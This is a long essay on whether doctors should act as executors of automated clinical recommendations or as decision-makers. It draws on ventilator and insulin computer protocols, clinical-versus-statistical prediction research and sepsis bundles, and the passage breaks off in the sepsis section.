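# The technician-executor model: doctors as people who carry out automated recommendations

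## Two views of what a doctor is for

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations while they work. It ranges from simple pop-ups about drug allergies to systems that search a patient's whole record and recommend a treatment. Anyone who designs such a tool has to make assumptions about the doctors who will use it. One possible assumption is that a doctor's role is to apply knowledge by following procedures, so departures from guidance count as error or bias. Critics call this view the technician-executor model. They prefer the decision-maker model, which holds that the doctor's own judgement adds something of value and that decision support should inform and use it.

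The software comes in two broad kinds. Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016), in *Predicting the Future*, compared the older kind, the expert system, to an ideal medical student, because it applies general, human-written rules to a new patient. They compared machine learning to a doctor in residency, who learns rules from cases. Either kind can produce an automated recommendation, meaning a named action for a particular patient. The two models of the doctor's role disagree mostly about recommendations, such as "Start this drug," rather than information, such as "Her risk of stroke this year is 5%."

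### One recommendation on a screen

A hypothetical patient, a 78-year-old woman, has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. She takes no anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), and the software recommends apixaban, 5 mg twice a day. Her doctor has just learned that she has fallen twice this winter and that her stools have been black for the past week, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. Neither fact is in her record.

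A designer who holds the technician-executor model would have the software fill in the order before the doctor opens the chart, so that the doctor could sign it with one click. The order would be worded as an instruction, such as "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily", with little beneath it except the name of the guideline, since weighing the reasons again is not the doctor's job. Refusing would take longer than agreeing, because the doctor would have to choose from a menu of permitted reasons and perhaps call a pharmacist. The hospital would track the percentage of each doctor's eligible patients who were on the drug.

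On the decision-maker model, the screen would open with estimates of her yearly risk of stroke and serious bleeding, with and without the drug, and the record entries used to make them. It would show "start now", "check for bleeding first" and "no drug" side by side, with no order pre-filled, under wording such as "Consider anticoagulation. No bleeding on record." A doctor could refuse as quickly as agree, and could type a reason that corrects the record and reaches the people who maintain the tool. The hospital would count strokes and bleeds and review a sample of refusals to see how they turned out.

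The pre-filled order is a nudge, a change in how a screen presents options that steers a choice without forbidding any of them. The side-by-side list also steers, because no screen layout is neutral. A refusal is an override, a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or act against a recommendation.

Suppose the doctor overrides the software because of the falls. The recommendation was probably right, because most cardiology guidelines don't treat a risk of falling by itself as a reason to withhold the drug. But if the doctor overrides it because of the black stools, the doctor was right, since starting the drug before anyone had looked for a bleed could have been dangerous. The hospital's percentage counts both overrides the same way.

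A recommendation can also change what a doctor does without changing what the doctor believes. Refusing it takes time and explanation, and leaves the doctor open to blame if the patient later has a stroke. Let *b* be the benefit to the patient that the doctor expects from departing from the recommendation, and let *c* be the burden that departing places on the doctor, measured on the same scale. A conscientious doctor would depart whenever *b* > 0 if there were no such burden, but with it departs only when *b* > *c*. Every patient for whom *b* lies between 0 and *c* therefore gets a treatment that her own doctor thinks second best.

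Whether that is bad depends on how good the doctor's estimates of *b* are. If they are mostly noise, most of the small positive estimates are mistakes, and making refusal slightly awkward screens them out. This is the best argument for awkward refusal under the technician-executor model. If the estimates rest on things the doctor has seen that are missing from the software's data, the awkwardness discards that information. Black stools would give a *b* large enough to exceed most values of *c*. Problems are more likely when an observation gives a smaller *b*, or when a hospital keeps raising *c*.

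### Where the term comes from

The term "technician-executor model" comes from a commentary of about 2019. Critics of the model say it defines the doctor's role as applying knowledge by following procedures, and they describe the doctor as a "supplicant" to technology, institutions and systems. Under the model so defined, a doctor's own way of deciding is a source of bias or error and should be reduced.

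They compare this with the way medicine talks about patient "compliance". Calling a patient "non-compliant" when she stops taking her tablets implies that the prescription is settled and her reasons are irrelevant. Talking about doctors' compliance with alerts treats their reasons the same way. This seems right as a point about language, and the two overrides above show why reasons matter. But the comparison is limited, because a patient may refuse a treatment on the grounds that the body is hers, while a doctor has no such right over somebody else's body. A doctor's freedom to depart from guidance is valuable only to the extent that it helps patients.

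"Technician-executor" is a label used by critics, and hardly anyone would claim it, so it matters whether the people they apply it to actually hold the view. The critics trace its basic premise to a 2016 essay by Obermeyer, an emergency physician, and Emanuel, a medical ethicist. They read the essay as arguing that algorithms can sift clinical variables and connect them to fuzzy outcomes far better than people can.

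Obermeyer and Emanuel predicted that within "years, not decades", machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" and machines would read images more accurately than people. Over the same period, they expected algorithms that monitor patients' vital signs to replace parts of anaesthesia and intensive care. They noted that an algorithm performs as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. In their own early work on prognosis, a model trained on patients with metastatic cancer identified large groups in which nearly everyone died and others in which about one in ten did.

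The part about fuzzy outcomes is close to the reverse of what they wrote. They expected diagnosis to change more slowly than imaging, over about a decade. Their first reason was that conditions such as sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis have no clear gold standard for training an algorithm. They added that much of the useful data is in free text and that each diagnosis needs its own model. They also warned that "predictors are not causes" and that data can mislead because of how people collect it. For example, lactate, a blood test, may predict death well, but doctors order it for only a small and unrepresentative set of patients. They ended by calling machine learning an indispensable tool for clinicians who want to understand their patients, which does not portray the doctor as a supplicant. Still, the critics may have been right about where the argument was heading, since by 2026 Emanuel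 was making the case for AI that decides without a doctor.

There are good reasons to accept the premise, whoever holds it. Patients are older than they used to be, have more illnesses at once, take more drugs, see more specialists and undergo more tests. A problem that was once routine, such as newly found atrial fibrillation, now requires several separate decisions. A doctor reading a heart tracing looks for a handful of features, while a program can go through every beat of a recording that lasts for days.

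However, a program trained on medical records learns partly from what people decided. Suppose it learns to predict stroke from past emergency visits. A past case counts as a stroke only if the patient came in, a doctor ordered a scan and somebody entered the diagnosis. The program is therefore predicting those decisions as much as the blocked artery, and it will miss the same people the doctors missed. Noticing this requires knowing how clinicians produce the data. This is a reason to have doctors help build and test algorithms, but a much weaker reason to have the doctor at the bedside overrule one.

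An algorithm's better predictions justify having the doctor carry out its recommendation only if someone has already established what the treatment would do and how the patient weighs the possible outcomes. A program that forecast strokes perfectly would still not show what apixaban would do for the 78-year-old woman, because that is a causal question, which trials answer. It also would not determine how she weighs a stroke against a bleed.

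### Technical rationality

The worry about doctors who merely apply rules is older than machine learning. In *Clinical judgement and the medical profession*, Kienle and Kiene (2011) called this way of working "technical rationality", a term from Donald Schön's 1983 book on how professionals think. Under this model, practitioners hand problems to researchers, who solve them and send back directions for the practitioners to apply. In Kienle and Kiene's account, medicine fits the model fairly well. Companies develop a drug, statisticians test it, agencies license it, reviewers assess it and guideline panels turn the result into advice. The doctor then checks whether the patient matches the inclusion criteria of the best study and whether the treatment suits the patient's wishes. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, this means confirming her diagnosis, age and blood pressure, asking what she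 thinks, and signing.

Kienle and Kiene thought this model "grossly oversimplified", and good only for simple, repetitive situations and for novices. They named three features of expert practice that it leaves out:

- tacit knowledge, the skill that experts have and cannot fully put into rules (an expert who tries to follow explicit rules may slip back to a beginner's level);
- reflection in action, in which a practitioner who meets something unexpected starts to investigate it on the spot;
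- Gestalt cognition, the grasp of a pattern as a whole.

None of these would much trouble a defender of the technician-executor model, who could grant that experts have tacit knowledge and still ask whether using it makes patients better off. So the more important part of their paper is its argument that a doctor can sometimes tell that a treatment worked in a single patient without a comparison group. The evidence is a match between the pattern of the cause and the pattern of the effect. In one example, doctors injected botulinum toxin at ten points in an excessively sweaty palm, and a day later there were ten dry patches around those points. In another, a man's persistent hiccups stopped when he smoked marijuana, came back the next day, and stopped for good when he smoked it again.

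The ten dry patches are convincing, but apixaban could never produce evidence of that kind. Its purpose is to prevent strokes, and a stroke that does not happen leaves no pattern for a doctor to observe, even over thirty years of prescribing anticoagulants. Kienle and Kiene accepted that their method works only where such patterns are available, and that nobody knows how often that is. The best evidence they could offer was a review of 122 interventions in one general practice, which counted 82 as evidence-based, 51 of them based on convincing non-experimental evidence. They also observed that for treatments with good trial results, between 50% and 99% of patients typically get no benefit. This is a fair criticism of treating everyone alike, but it supports relying on the doctor's judgement only if the doctor can tell in advance who will benefit.

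Kienle and Kiene are less convincing when they say that the low reputation of clinical judgement came from anecdotes and philosophical fashion rather than systematic study. Psychologists have compared expert predictions with simple statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. These comparisons do not refute the paper, because they concern prediction and Kienle and Kiene were writing about judging whether a treatment has worked. But they do give more reason to distrust clinical judgement than the paper acknowledges.

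A guideline does not have to reduce doctors to matching patients with rules. *Surviving Sepsis Update* (Davis, 2018) points out that the 2016 international guidelines on sepsis state that their recommendations cannot replace the clinician's decision-making. But the American federal health insurance agency had adopted the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's bundles as what Davis called rigid measures, which affect what hospitals earn. A bundle is a short set of care steps for staff to complete together within a time limit; the campaign's 2018 version, as summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, has five steps to begin within one hour. A measure like that leaves out the guideline's reservation about judgement, so it can turn a doctor into an executor even when the guideline's writers did not intend this.

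### Three claims that people run together

Critics of the technician-executor model tend to mix up three claims that could each be true without the others: that doctors are becoming executors, that they should be, and that designers should build tools as if they were.

Many people now claim that doctors are becoming executors. Natali (2025), in a review of deskilling (the loss of an ability through relying on a tool that performs it), described a shift from diagnosing and treating patients to validating what AI recommends. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *AI in health care is quietly displacing physicians* (2026), calls this the "validation trap" and attributes it to many small workflow decisions that each make economic sense. The Hospitalist's *AI alerts versus clinical judgment* distinguishes supervising a system from owning a decision. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives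 two examples from practice. In a Utah partnership announced in January 2026, an AI system supports the renewal of prescriptions. In a primary care programme at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, an AI agent takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and treatment, then passes a summary to the doctor.

These examples show that the order of work has changed, but not yet that doctors have become executors. A doctor who has enough time and information to disagree with the AI's draft, and sometimes does, is still making the decision, but one who has ninety seconds per draft probably isn't, even if that is officially their job. The useful evidence would be how often doctors change drafts that need changing. Doctors' own accounts are not a reliable guide. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows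 me one road*, interviewed physicians about decision support and found that almost all of them highly valued keeping final responsibility, but that what they meant by it did not demand very much. The physicians also tended to protect from automation the parts of the job they saw as central to who they were, which are not necessarily the parts that people do best.

Whether doctors *should* be executors is a separate question, and the answer could easily vary from task to task. Doctors obviously know things the software does not, but the case for letting them depart from its recommendations depends on whether their departures, taken together, leave patients better off. Suppose ten doctors override the apixaban recommendation, eight mistakenly because of falls and two soundly because of black stools. If each mistaken override loses a patient one unit of expected health and each sound one saves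 five, the overrides lose 8 units and save 10, so they do good overall even though 80% of them are wrong. If a sound override saves only three units, they do harm overall. Neither a high rate of mistaken overrides nor a moving story about the two sound ones is therefore enough to settle the question. The best option would be a screen that showed the eight doctors how weak a reason falls are and did not interfere with the other two, which is a reason to inform doctors even where most of their overrides are mistakes.

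The sum also depends on everyone agreeing what a unit of health is. A woman who has watched her sister live with a stroke may, to avoid one herself, accept a higher risk of bleeding than the average patient would. One popular answer is to have machines predict and physicians interpret and decide. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Applying a human touch to EMRs and AI* reports a commentary that recommends this. Dividing the work this way deals with the objection that predictors are not causes, but it deals less well with values, because the values that matter are the patient's, and a doctor can ignore those as thoroughly as a program can. Laws that require a doctor to make the decision have the same limitation.

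The claim about design does not follow from the claim about what doctors should do. Someone who thinks doctors should always follow the algorithm in some task might conclude that the hospital should automate the task outright and stop asking doctors to sign off. In *Clinical considerations when applying machine learning to decision-support tasks versus automation*, Jamieson (2019) rejected the idea that decision support is a halfway stage to automation, because a tool that supports a person raises problems that full automation does not: how it fits in with the person's other tasks, how the person comes to trust it, and how it affects the work. A tool designed for an executor leaves these problems unaddressed but still depends on a person to catch its mistakes.

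Such a tool does not get rid of judgement either. Lintern and Motavalli (2018) argue that the prevailing approach to designing health information systems substitutes the designer's judgement for the clinician's and relies on oversimplified rules. Somebody decided which patients the apixaban screen would count as eligible, and how much bleeding risk was too much, months before this patient walked in. A committee with the trial data may well choose better than a tired doctor at the end of a clinic. But the committee could not have known about this patient's black stools, and the form has no place to enter them.

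Richard and Meinard tried to explain why physicians do not accept diagnostic decision support for the situations they customarily handle. They proposed an "adjustive" approach, in which the system gives doctors the patient data they need when they need it but leaves the diagnosis to them, even in everyday cases. This is in tension with the view of Kienle and Kiene, who were willing to leave simple, repetitive situations to technical rationality and wanted to keep judgement for complex ones. Competent doctors need instructions least in everyday cases, but these are also the cases where reliable instructions are easiest to write and where a small, steady rate of human error adds up over thousands of patients.

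## Computer protocols for ventilators and insulin

The case for having clinicians follow instructions is strongest in intensive care. A ventilator's settings need small changes many times a day, and a patient on an insulin drip may need a new dose every hour or two, so small errors have many chances to recur. Staff choose these changes mostly from numbers they already measure, so a computer can use nearly the same information. Facts missing from the record, like the black stools of the woman with atrial fibrillation, matter less often here.

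Alan Morris, a lung and intensive care specialist at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, began writing rules for these decisions with colleagues in 1985. They used one of the first sets in a randomised trial of a machine that supports failing lungs by treating the blood outside the body. If doctors had ventilated the two groups of patients differently, nobody could have told whether the machine or the ventilation caused any difference in results. So the group wrote a computer protocol, a set of rules detailed enough to give different clinicians the same instruction when they have the same patient data. Fourteen people came to the first meeting, among them lung specialists, anaesthetists, nurses, a respiratory therapist and a graduate student in medical informatics. When they could not find an answer in trials, they talked until they agreed on something reasonable.

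### From a blood test to an instruction

In his chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), Morris complained that most trial protocols are too vague to produce the same care twice. One published trial in newborns called for "aggressive weaning" from the ventilator if blood gases stayed in range, which two doctors could easily read in two ways. As a contrast he gave a rule for PEEP, the pressure that a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath to stop them collapsing. Too much PEEP can overstretch the lungs. The rule lowers it by 1 cm of water if all of these conditions hold:

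- the oxygen pressure in the patient's arterial blood has fallen by less than 10 mmHg since the last measurement, or has risen;
- the two measurements are more than 10 minutes and less than 2 hours apart;
- the patient is breathing more than 80% oxygen;
- PEEP is above 15 cm of water.

Suppose a patient is breathing 85% oxygen at a PEEP of 16. Her arterial oxygen pressure was 68 mmHg at 10:00 and is 64 at 11:15. Because the pressure fell by less than 10 over 75 minutes, and her oxygen percentage and PEEP are both above their thresholds, the computer displays a single instruction, to lower PEEP to 15. The clinician at the bedside accepts or declines it. If the second reading had been 57, the fall would have been 11 and this rule would not have applied. Once her PEEP is lowered to 15, it will no longer exceed the rule's threshold of 15, so a different rule has to apply at her next reading.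 A full protocol runs on a computer because it needs so many of these rules.

The group's insulin protocol works the same way. A nurse enters the latest blood glucose, and the screen shows a new drip rate with boxes marked Accept and Decline. A nurse who declines gives a reason, and the developers review the overrides to find rules to change. Other changes came out of meetings. When doctors at eight academic hospitals worried about glucose falling dangerously low, the developers shortened the wait before the next test from two hours to one for any patient already below the target range. They tested each new version on stored past cases to check that nothing else had changed by accident.

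People make mistakes when they work through such rules by hand. Healthcare in Europe describes a project whose lead, Gurkan Camok, found six places in an insulin protocol where staff made mistakes. For example, they chose the wrong glucose band or forgot to convert a two-hour change into an hourly one, and an early mistake affected the final dose. So even people who want clinicians to follow rules have a reason to let software do the calculations.

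### The argument from unwanted variation

Researchers have known since the 1970s that similar patients get different treatment depending on where they live and who treats them. The usual defence is that patients differ too. Morris replied that this defence depends on two assumptions: that clinicians can reliably fit treatment to the individual, even where nobody has good evidence about which treatment is better, and that variety is useful because it leads to discoveries.

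He doubted both. He wrote that people can handle only about four ideas at once when making a decision, while an intensive care patient has hundreds of variables. Many of the improvements modern medicine looks for are also small, with odds ratios of 3 or less, and most doctors would never notice them in their own patients. Doctors can therefore confidently disagree for decades without anyone learning who was right.

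A little algebra shows what the first assumption requires. Let *u* be the difference between the best PEEP for one patient and the best PEEP for the average patient, with variance σ<sub>u</sub>² across patients, and suppose harm grows with the square of the distance from the best setting. A rule that gives everybody the average setting leaves an average harm of σ<sub>u</sub>². Now take a doctor who detects a fraction *k* of each patient's difference, but whose choices also vary, with variance σ<sub>e</sub>², for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. That doctor leaves an average harm of (1 − *k*)²σ<sub>u</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>², and so beats the rule only if

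σ<sub>e</sub>² < [1 − (1 − *k*)²] σ<sub>u</sub>².

If *u* has a standard deviation of 3 cm of water and the doctor detects half of it, the right-hand side is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, so the doctor's inconsistency must stay below about 2.6 cm. If the doctor detects only a fifth of it, the limit is 1.8 cm. Morris's protocols are harder to beat than this simple rule because they respond to the patient's measurements and so pick up part of *u*, which means the doctor's advantage has to come from whatever the measurements leave out.

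### Clinical and statistical judgement

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, covered twenty studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. According to the forensic science paper *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Meehl found that statistical predictions consistently outperformed those of skilled people, and clinical psychologists were hostile to this finding.

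The best-known later meta-analysis, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas in studies where they had information from interviewing the person. This counts against the idea that what a doctor learns at the bedside gives them an advantage over a formula, although an interview with a psychologist is not much like a patient's report of black stools.

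Another line of research is closer to Morris's point about consistency. In what psychologists call bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple equation to a judge's past judgements and uses it in the judge's place. The equation weighs the evidence roughly as the judge does, but the same way every time, so if it does better, that is probably because it removes the judge's inconsistency, σ<sub>e</sub>². *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* lists several such comparisons with medical experts, and the differences are small. The equation did better by 0.07 than nine nuclear medicine physicians estimating the chance of coronary artery disease, and by 0.08 than thirteen physicians rating heart failure. It did worse by 0.05 than forty general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant. In the last two comparisons, the "right answer" was another expert's opinion.

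The pooled results also need to be treated with caution. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found that earlier meta-analyses of such judgement studies had not properly corrected for features of study design. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* criticises many reviews for mixing medicine with finance and education, and adds that simple rules of thumb, which some psychologists propose as models of human judgement, sometimes beat statistical models.

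Doctors' estimates of how long patients in palliative cancer care will live, for example, are often inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic. The research as a whole removes any presumption that a doctor's prediction is better than a formula's. But a 10% average gain in predicting outcomes doesn't show how many patients would live longer if doctors followed a treatment protocol, which has to be measured in a trial where some doctors follow one.

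### Trials on ventilators

East, Heermann and colleagues (1999), in *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation*, randomised 200 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, at ten American medical centres. In one group, clinicians received instructions from a computer protocol. The protocol ran for 32,055 hours and generated 38,546 instructions, a little more than one an hour, and clinicians followed 94% of them.

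Survival (p = 0.49) and time in intensive care did not differ between the groups, but patients in the protocol group had lower organ failure scores (p = 0.04) and much less lung injury from overstretching (p < 0.001). The lung injury result is more convincing because the statistics are stronger and ventilator settings directly control how far a lung stretches. With about a hundred patients in each group, the trial could reliably have detected only a huge difference in deaths, of perhaps twenty percentage points, so it left open whether the protocol improves survival. The trial is good evidence that clinicians in ordinary hospitals will follow a detailed protocol, and fair evidence that patients come to less harm when they do.

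Part of the benefit may have come from consistency alone. In the Institute of Medicine chapter, Morris reported that computer protocols performed better than clinicians who had adopted the same goals and general rules. If consistency explains the difference, the clinicians followed those rules less often than they intended.

The clearest survival benefit in this area came from the content of the instructions. In 2000 the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, reported a trial in 861 patients that compared small breaths from the ventilator with the larger ones then customary. Detailed written rules governed the ventilator settings in both groups. Of the patients on small breaths, 31% died, compared with 40% of the others. Clinicians followed a protocol closely in both groups, so doing so cannot explain the difference. It did make the difference detectable, which was Morris's original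 reason for wanting protocols.

Some systems don't need a clinician to accept their recommendations, so they have no executor. Akhtar (2006), in *Ventilator Weaning*, described a multicentre randomised trial of a closed-loop system, in which software adjusts the ventilator while patients are being weaned off it. Compared with weaning directed by physicians, the system shortened both the time on the ventilator and the stay in intensive care. That result supports automating this task, which Jamieson argued is different from building a tool for a person to use.

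A more recent trial went less well. Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024) tested software that fits a mathematical model to each patient's lungs and circulation and recommends ventilator settings. It also simulates what a change would do and displays the trade-offs, so it resembles the decision-maker's version of the apixaban screen. The trial randomised 95 patients with ARDS in Britain, France and Austria during the COVID-19 pandemic, and staff followed about 60% of the advice. The main outcome was driving pressure, the pressure that stretches the lungs with each breath. Among the 67 patients in whom the researchers could measure it, the difference was 0.34 cm of water, with a confidence interval from 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher. A few secondary measures of gas exchange improved, but the researchers tested many secondary measures and did not correct for the number of tests.

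The trial with the 60% figure and the earlier one with 94% differed too much in date, patients and software to show whether seeing the trade-offs makes doctors less likely to take good advice. Nobody reported how the rejected advice would have turned out, so the staff may have been right to reject it.

Staff may not keep to an installed protocol once the researchers have gone, either. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* studied thirteen intensive care units in a health system that already had computerised ventilator protocols. In 38% of the cases studied, the patient still spent at least one period on settings outside the lung-protective range. Staff carried out 48% of the new alert's recommendations within two hours. However, the alert was correct about who had ARDS only an estimated 63% of the time, so staff were presumably right not to act on some of the recommendations.

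### Insulin in intensive care

The insulin protocol shows more clearly that high adherence does not guarantee good outcomes. The group at LDS Hospital developed it after a 2001 trial in Belgium reported that lowering patients' blood glucose to 80–110 mg/dL saved lives. *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically Ill patients* (2008) tested whether clinicians in four intensive care units would follow more than 90% of the protocol's recommendations. They did, accepting 92% to 98% of them across hospitals in the United States and Singapore. In another comparison, hospitals using a simple guideline, a paper protocol and the computer protocol got clearly different glucose results, but the results became almost identical after all the hospitals switched to the computer protocol.

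Severe hypoglycaemia, a glucose of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 0.3% of measurements, below the 0.5% limit the developers had set in advance. But for patients tested every two hours for five days, or 60 times each, that rate still means roughly one such reading for every six patients.

In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, randomised about 6,000 intensive care patients to tight or looser glucose control. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those under looser control, so the tight target that clinicians had been hitting so consistently was probably the wrong one.

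The earlier formula left out this possibility. If a rule aims at a setting that is wrong by an amount *B*, following it adds a harm of *B*² for every patient, and the more closely doctors comply, the more of that harm patients suffer. Doctors who each choose for themselves can also share a mistaken belief, but they rarely act on it so uniformly. Morris knew of this danger, and in the same chapter where he argued for compliance, he described a trial of drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats but increased deaths.

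The protocol did have the advantage of being easy to correct. Its developers changed it so that hospitals could set a different glucose target, and the discussions took less time than before because clinicians had come to trust it. It is harder to change the habits of a doctor who has used one target for years. NICE-SUGAR did not test the LDS protocol, so nobody can say that this software caused deaths. But the episode does show that a high acceptance rate is not evidence that patients are better off.

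### Insulin at home

Outside hospital, there is often no clinician available to do what a protocol does. People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin need frequent dose changes, but they may see a clinician only every three to six months. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a smart speaker that asked sixteen such patients each day about their glucose and insulin and then told them what dose to take. Another sixteen had their usual care and a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

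After eight weeks, 81% of the speaker group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the speaker, while fewer than half of the usual-care patients had reached it by the end of the trial. Average fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL in the speaker group and rose by 23 mg/dL in the usual-care group. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia, and the numbers of mild episodes were similar (11 and 10).

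These effects are large, but the trial had only 32 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. The participants knew which group they were in. The figures for taking insulin as directed, 83% against 50%, come from their own logs, so the gap may partly reflect how well each group kept them.

The "AI" in the trial only handled the conversation. The doses came from fixed rules based on professional guidelines. Each patient's clinician chose and approved the settings beforehand, and adjusted them later in four of the sixteen cases. The most likely reason for the result is that doses changed more often with the speaker, 7.3 times per patient compared with 1.6 without it. Patients in both groups saw their clinicians about 1.3 times. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether rules choose doses better than doctors do, but it shows that following a decent rule every day works far better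 than getting a doctor's judgement once in two months.

More sophisticated dosing software has not always helped. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, covers a crossover trial of ABC4D, a dose calculator for people with type 1 diabetes that learns from each person's earlier cases to adapt its advice. Among the 33 people analysed, glucose control was no better than with an ordinary calculator. They accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommendations for mealtime doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. The reviewers suspected that mistrust had weakened the effect. Another possibility is that the advice was no better, and that people with years of experience dosing themselves recognised this.

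### Untested decisions and unusual patients

One objection is that most decisions have no trial behind them. Morris, Horvat and colleagues, who write such protocols, accepted in *Computer clinical decision support that automates personalized clinical care* (2022) that evidence-based guidelines cover only a small fraction of the care clinicians deliver, and that trials will never answer every question. Even the smallest decisions can lack a trial. For example, no trial has compared retesting after one hour with retesting after two for a patient whose glucose has risen from 138 to 178 mg/dL in two hours and whose nurse has raised the insulin by one unit an hour.

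The developers reply that a clinician without a protocol also has to choose between one hour and two, and does so without writing down why. They aim for a reasonable rule and do not claim it is the correct one. They then judge the protocol as a whole by its results, which they consider better evidence than any supporting the individual rules.

This reply is partly right, since a shared guess is on average no worse than many different guesses and makes results easier to interpret. But if every hospital retests after two hours, nobody can compare that with retesting after one hour unless someone deliberately assigns the two rules to different patients. Morris proposed doing this through networks of hospitals on common protocols, which could enrol 200,000 intensive care patients within a few months. Unless hospitals run such experiments, a committee's guess can last as long as any doctor's habit.

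The other common objection is that a patient may not resemble the average patient in a trial. *The GUIDE-CDSS framework* describes a general shift in healthcare away from group averages and towards the individual. Defenders of computer protocols think the protocols already treat patients as individuals. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* argues that treatment stays individual if the patient's own data drive the protocol. Two patients under the same PEEP rule end up on different settings. Morris's group now uses "eActions" to mean computer protocols that lead different clinicians to the same action, and *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols* (2021) presents those actions as both replicable and personalised.

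However, the protocols personalise treatment only for what the software measures. Morris answers that clinicians cannot easily predict who will respond to a treatment. Kienle and Kiene complained that many patients get no benefit from drugs that do well in trials. If Morris is right, leaving the choice to the doctor would not fix this.

His answer works less well for patients' wishes, because patients can state these and nobody needs to predict them. Morris thought that building them into rules would be "daunting but surmountable". He also expected protocols to be better suited to adjusting treatment than to diagnosis, where the range of possibilities is wider. Both remarks narrow the claim considerably. The protocols that have done well adjust a treatment after someone has chosen both the treatment and its target.

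Clinicians can insist on choosing the target without a very good reason. When the developers adapted the insulin protocol for children, the doctors would not agree on one glucose target for every child, so the software let them pick a target for each. After seven patients, they were more willing to accept a single target.

### Are the clinicians executors?

Much about these protocols fits the technician-executor model. Morris said that clinicians comply adequately when they accept and carry out at least 90% of instructions. This threshold appears to count every departure as an error. The 2021 paper on eActions attributes the failings of unaided clinicians to cognitive limits and bias.

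But the 90% mark is also a test of the protocol. If clinicians decline a fifth of its instructions, patients in a trial are not getting the treatment that the protocol describes, and the developers have something to fix. Clinicians can decline an instruction with one click and a reason, and they often have a good reason. When researchers examined the overrides of the insulin protocol, which made up fewer than 6% of responses, they found patients in situations that the rules did not cover, where nurses seemed to have declined for safety.

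It matters that the protocol's users were nurses, because bedside nurses have always carried out doctors' orders for insulin. The protocol in effect replaces a fixed order with one that changes with the patient's condition. Doctors put their judgement into the rules beforehand, in meetings where specialists argued about how fast glucose should fall. Lintern and Motavalli would recognise this as replacing the clinician's judgement with a designer's, but here many of the designers were clinicians who used the protocol themselves and could get it changed. A doctor who joins the hospital ten years later and never attends such a meeting has less say in the rules.

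The technician-executor label fits the person at the bedside during routine care, but it fits the system as a whole rather badly. An override in Morris's system is valuable because it may show that a rule is wrong. Someone has to find out what happened to the patient afterwards, since a sensible-sounding reason for declining a recommendation may still be mistaken. The children's cancer department at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden does this, according to *The Value Equation*. When a child does not respond to a treatment protocol as expected, doctors adapt it and record both the change and its effect, and similar cases effectively form another arm of the trial.

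Hospitals can also adopt a protocol's rules without the rest of it. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* examined a protocol for taking intensive care patients off the ventilator. The hospital's record system encoded the protocol so inflexibly that it did not match how clinicians thought about the task. Staff who had followed the protocol had to take extra steps to get the system to record that they had.

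## Sepsis bundles and sepsis alerts

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *Effect of the hour-1 bundle on clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis* reports nearly 50 million new cases and about 10 million deaths worldwide each year.

The critics who named the technician-executor model used sepsis as an example, and sepsis care is harder to automate than insulin dosing. A nurse who starts an insulin protocol has already measured the patient's glucose, but no single test shows whether a patient has sepsis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) warn against using one test to rule it in or out. Staff therefore have to judge whether the sepsis rules apply to a patient before they can follow them.

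### The one-hour bundle

In April 2018 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign published a bundle of five steps for patients with suspected sepsis. Going by the summaries in NEJM Clinician and MDedge (2018), staff should do the following:

- measure lactate, which tends to rise in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and measure it again if it is above 2 mmol/L;
- take blood cultures, which a laboratory checks for bacteria, before giving antibiotics;
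- give broad-spectrum antibiotics, which work against many kinds of bacteria;
- give 30 mL of crystalloid (salt solution, into a vein) for each kilogram of body weight if blood pressure is low or lactate is 4 mmol/L or more;
- give vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, if blood pressure stays low.

Clinicians have one hour to start these steps, whereas earlier versions of the bundle set limits of three and six hours for finishing them.

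For a patient who comes to the emergency department, the hour starts at triage, when a nurse sorts patients by urgency. If triage is at 14:00, a doctor is free at 14:30 and the lactate result arrives at 14:50, the doctor has ten minutes left to decide. For a patient who comes from elsewhere, the hour starts at the earliest chart entry consistent with all the elements of sepsis. A reviewer can identify that moment afterwards even if nobody at the bedside noticed it.

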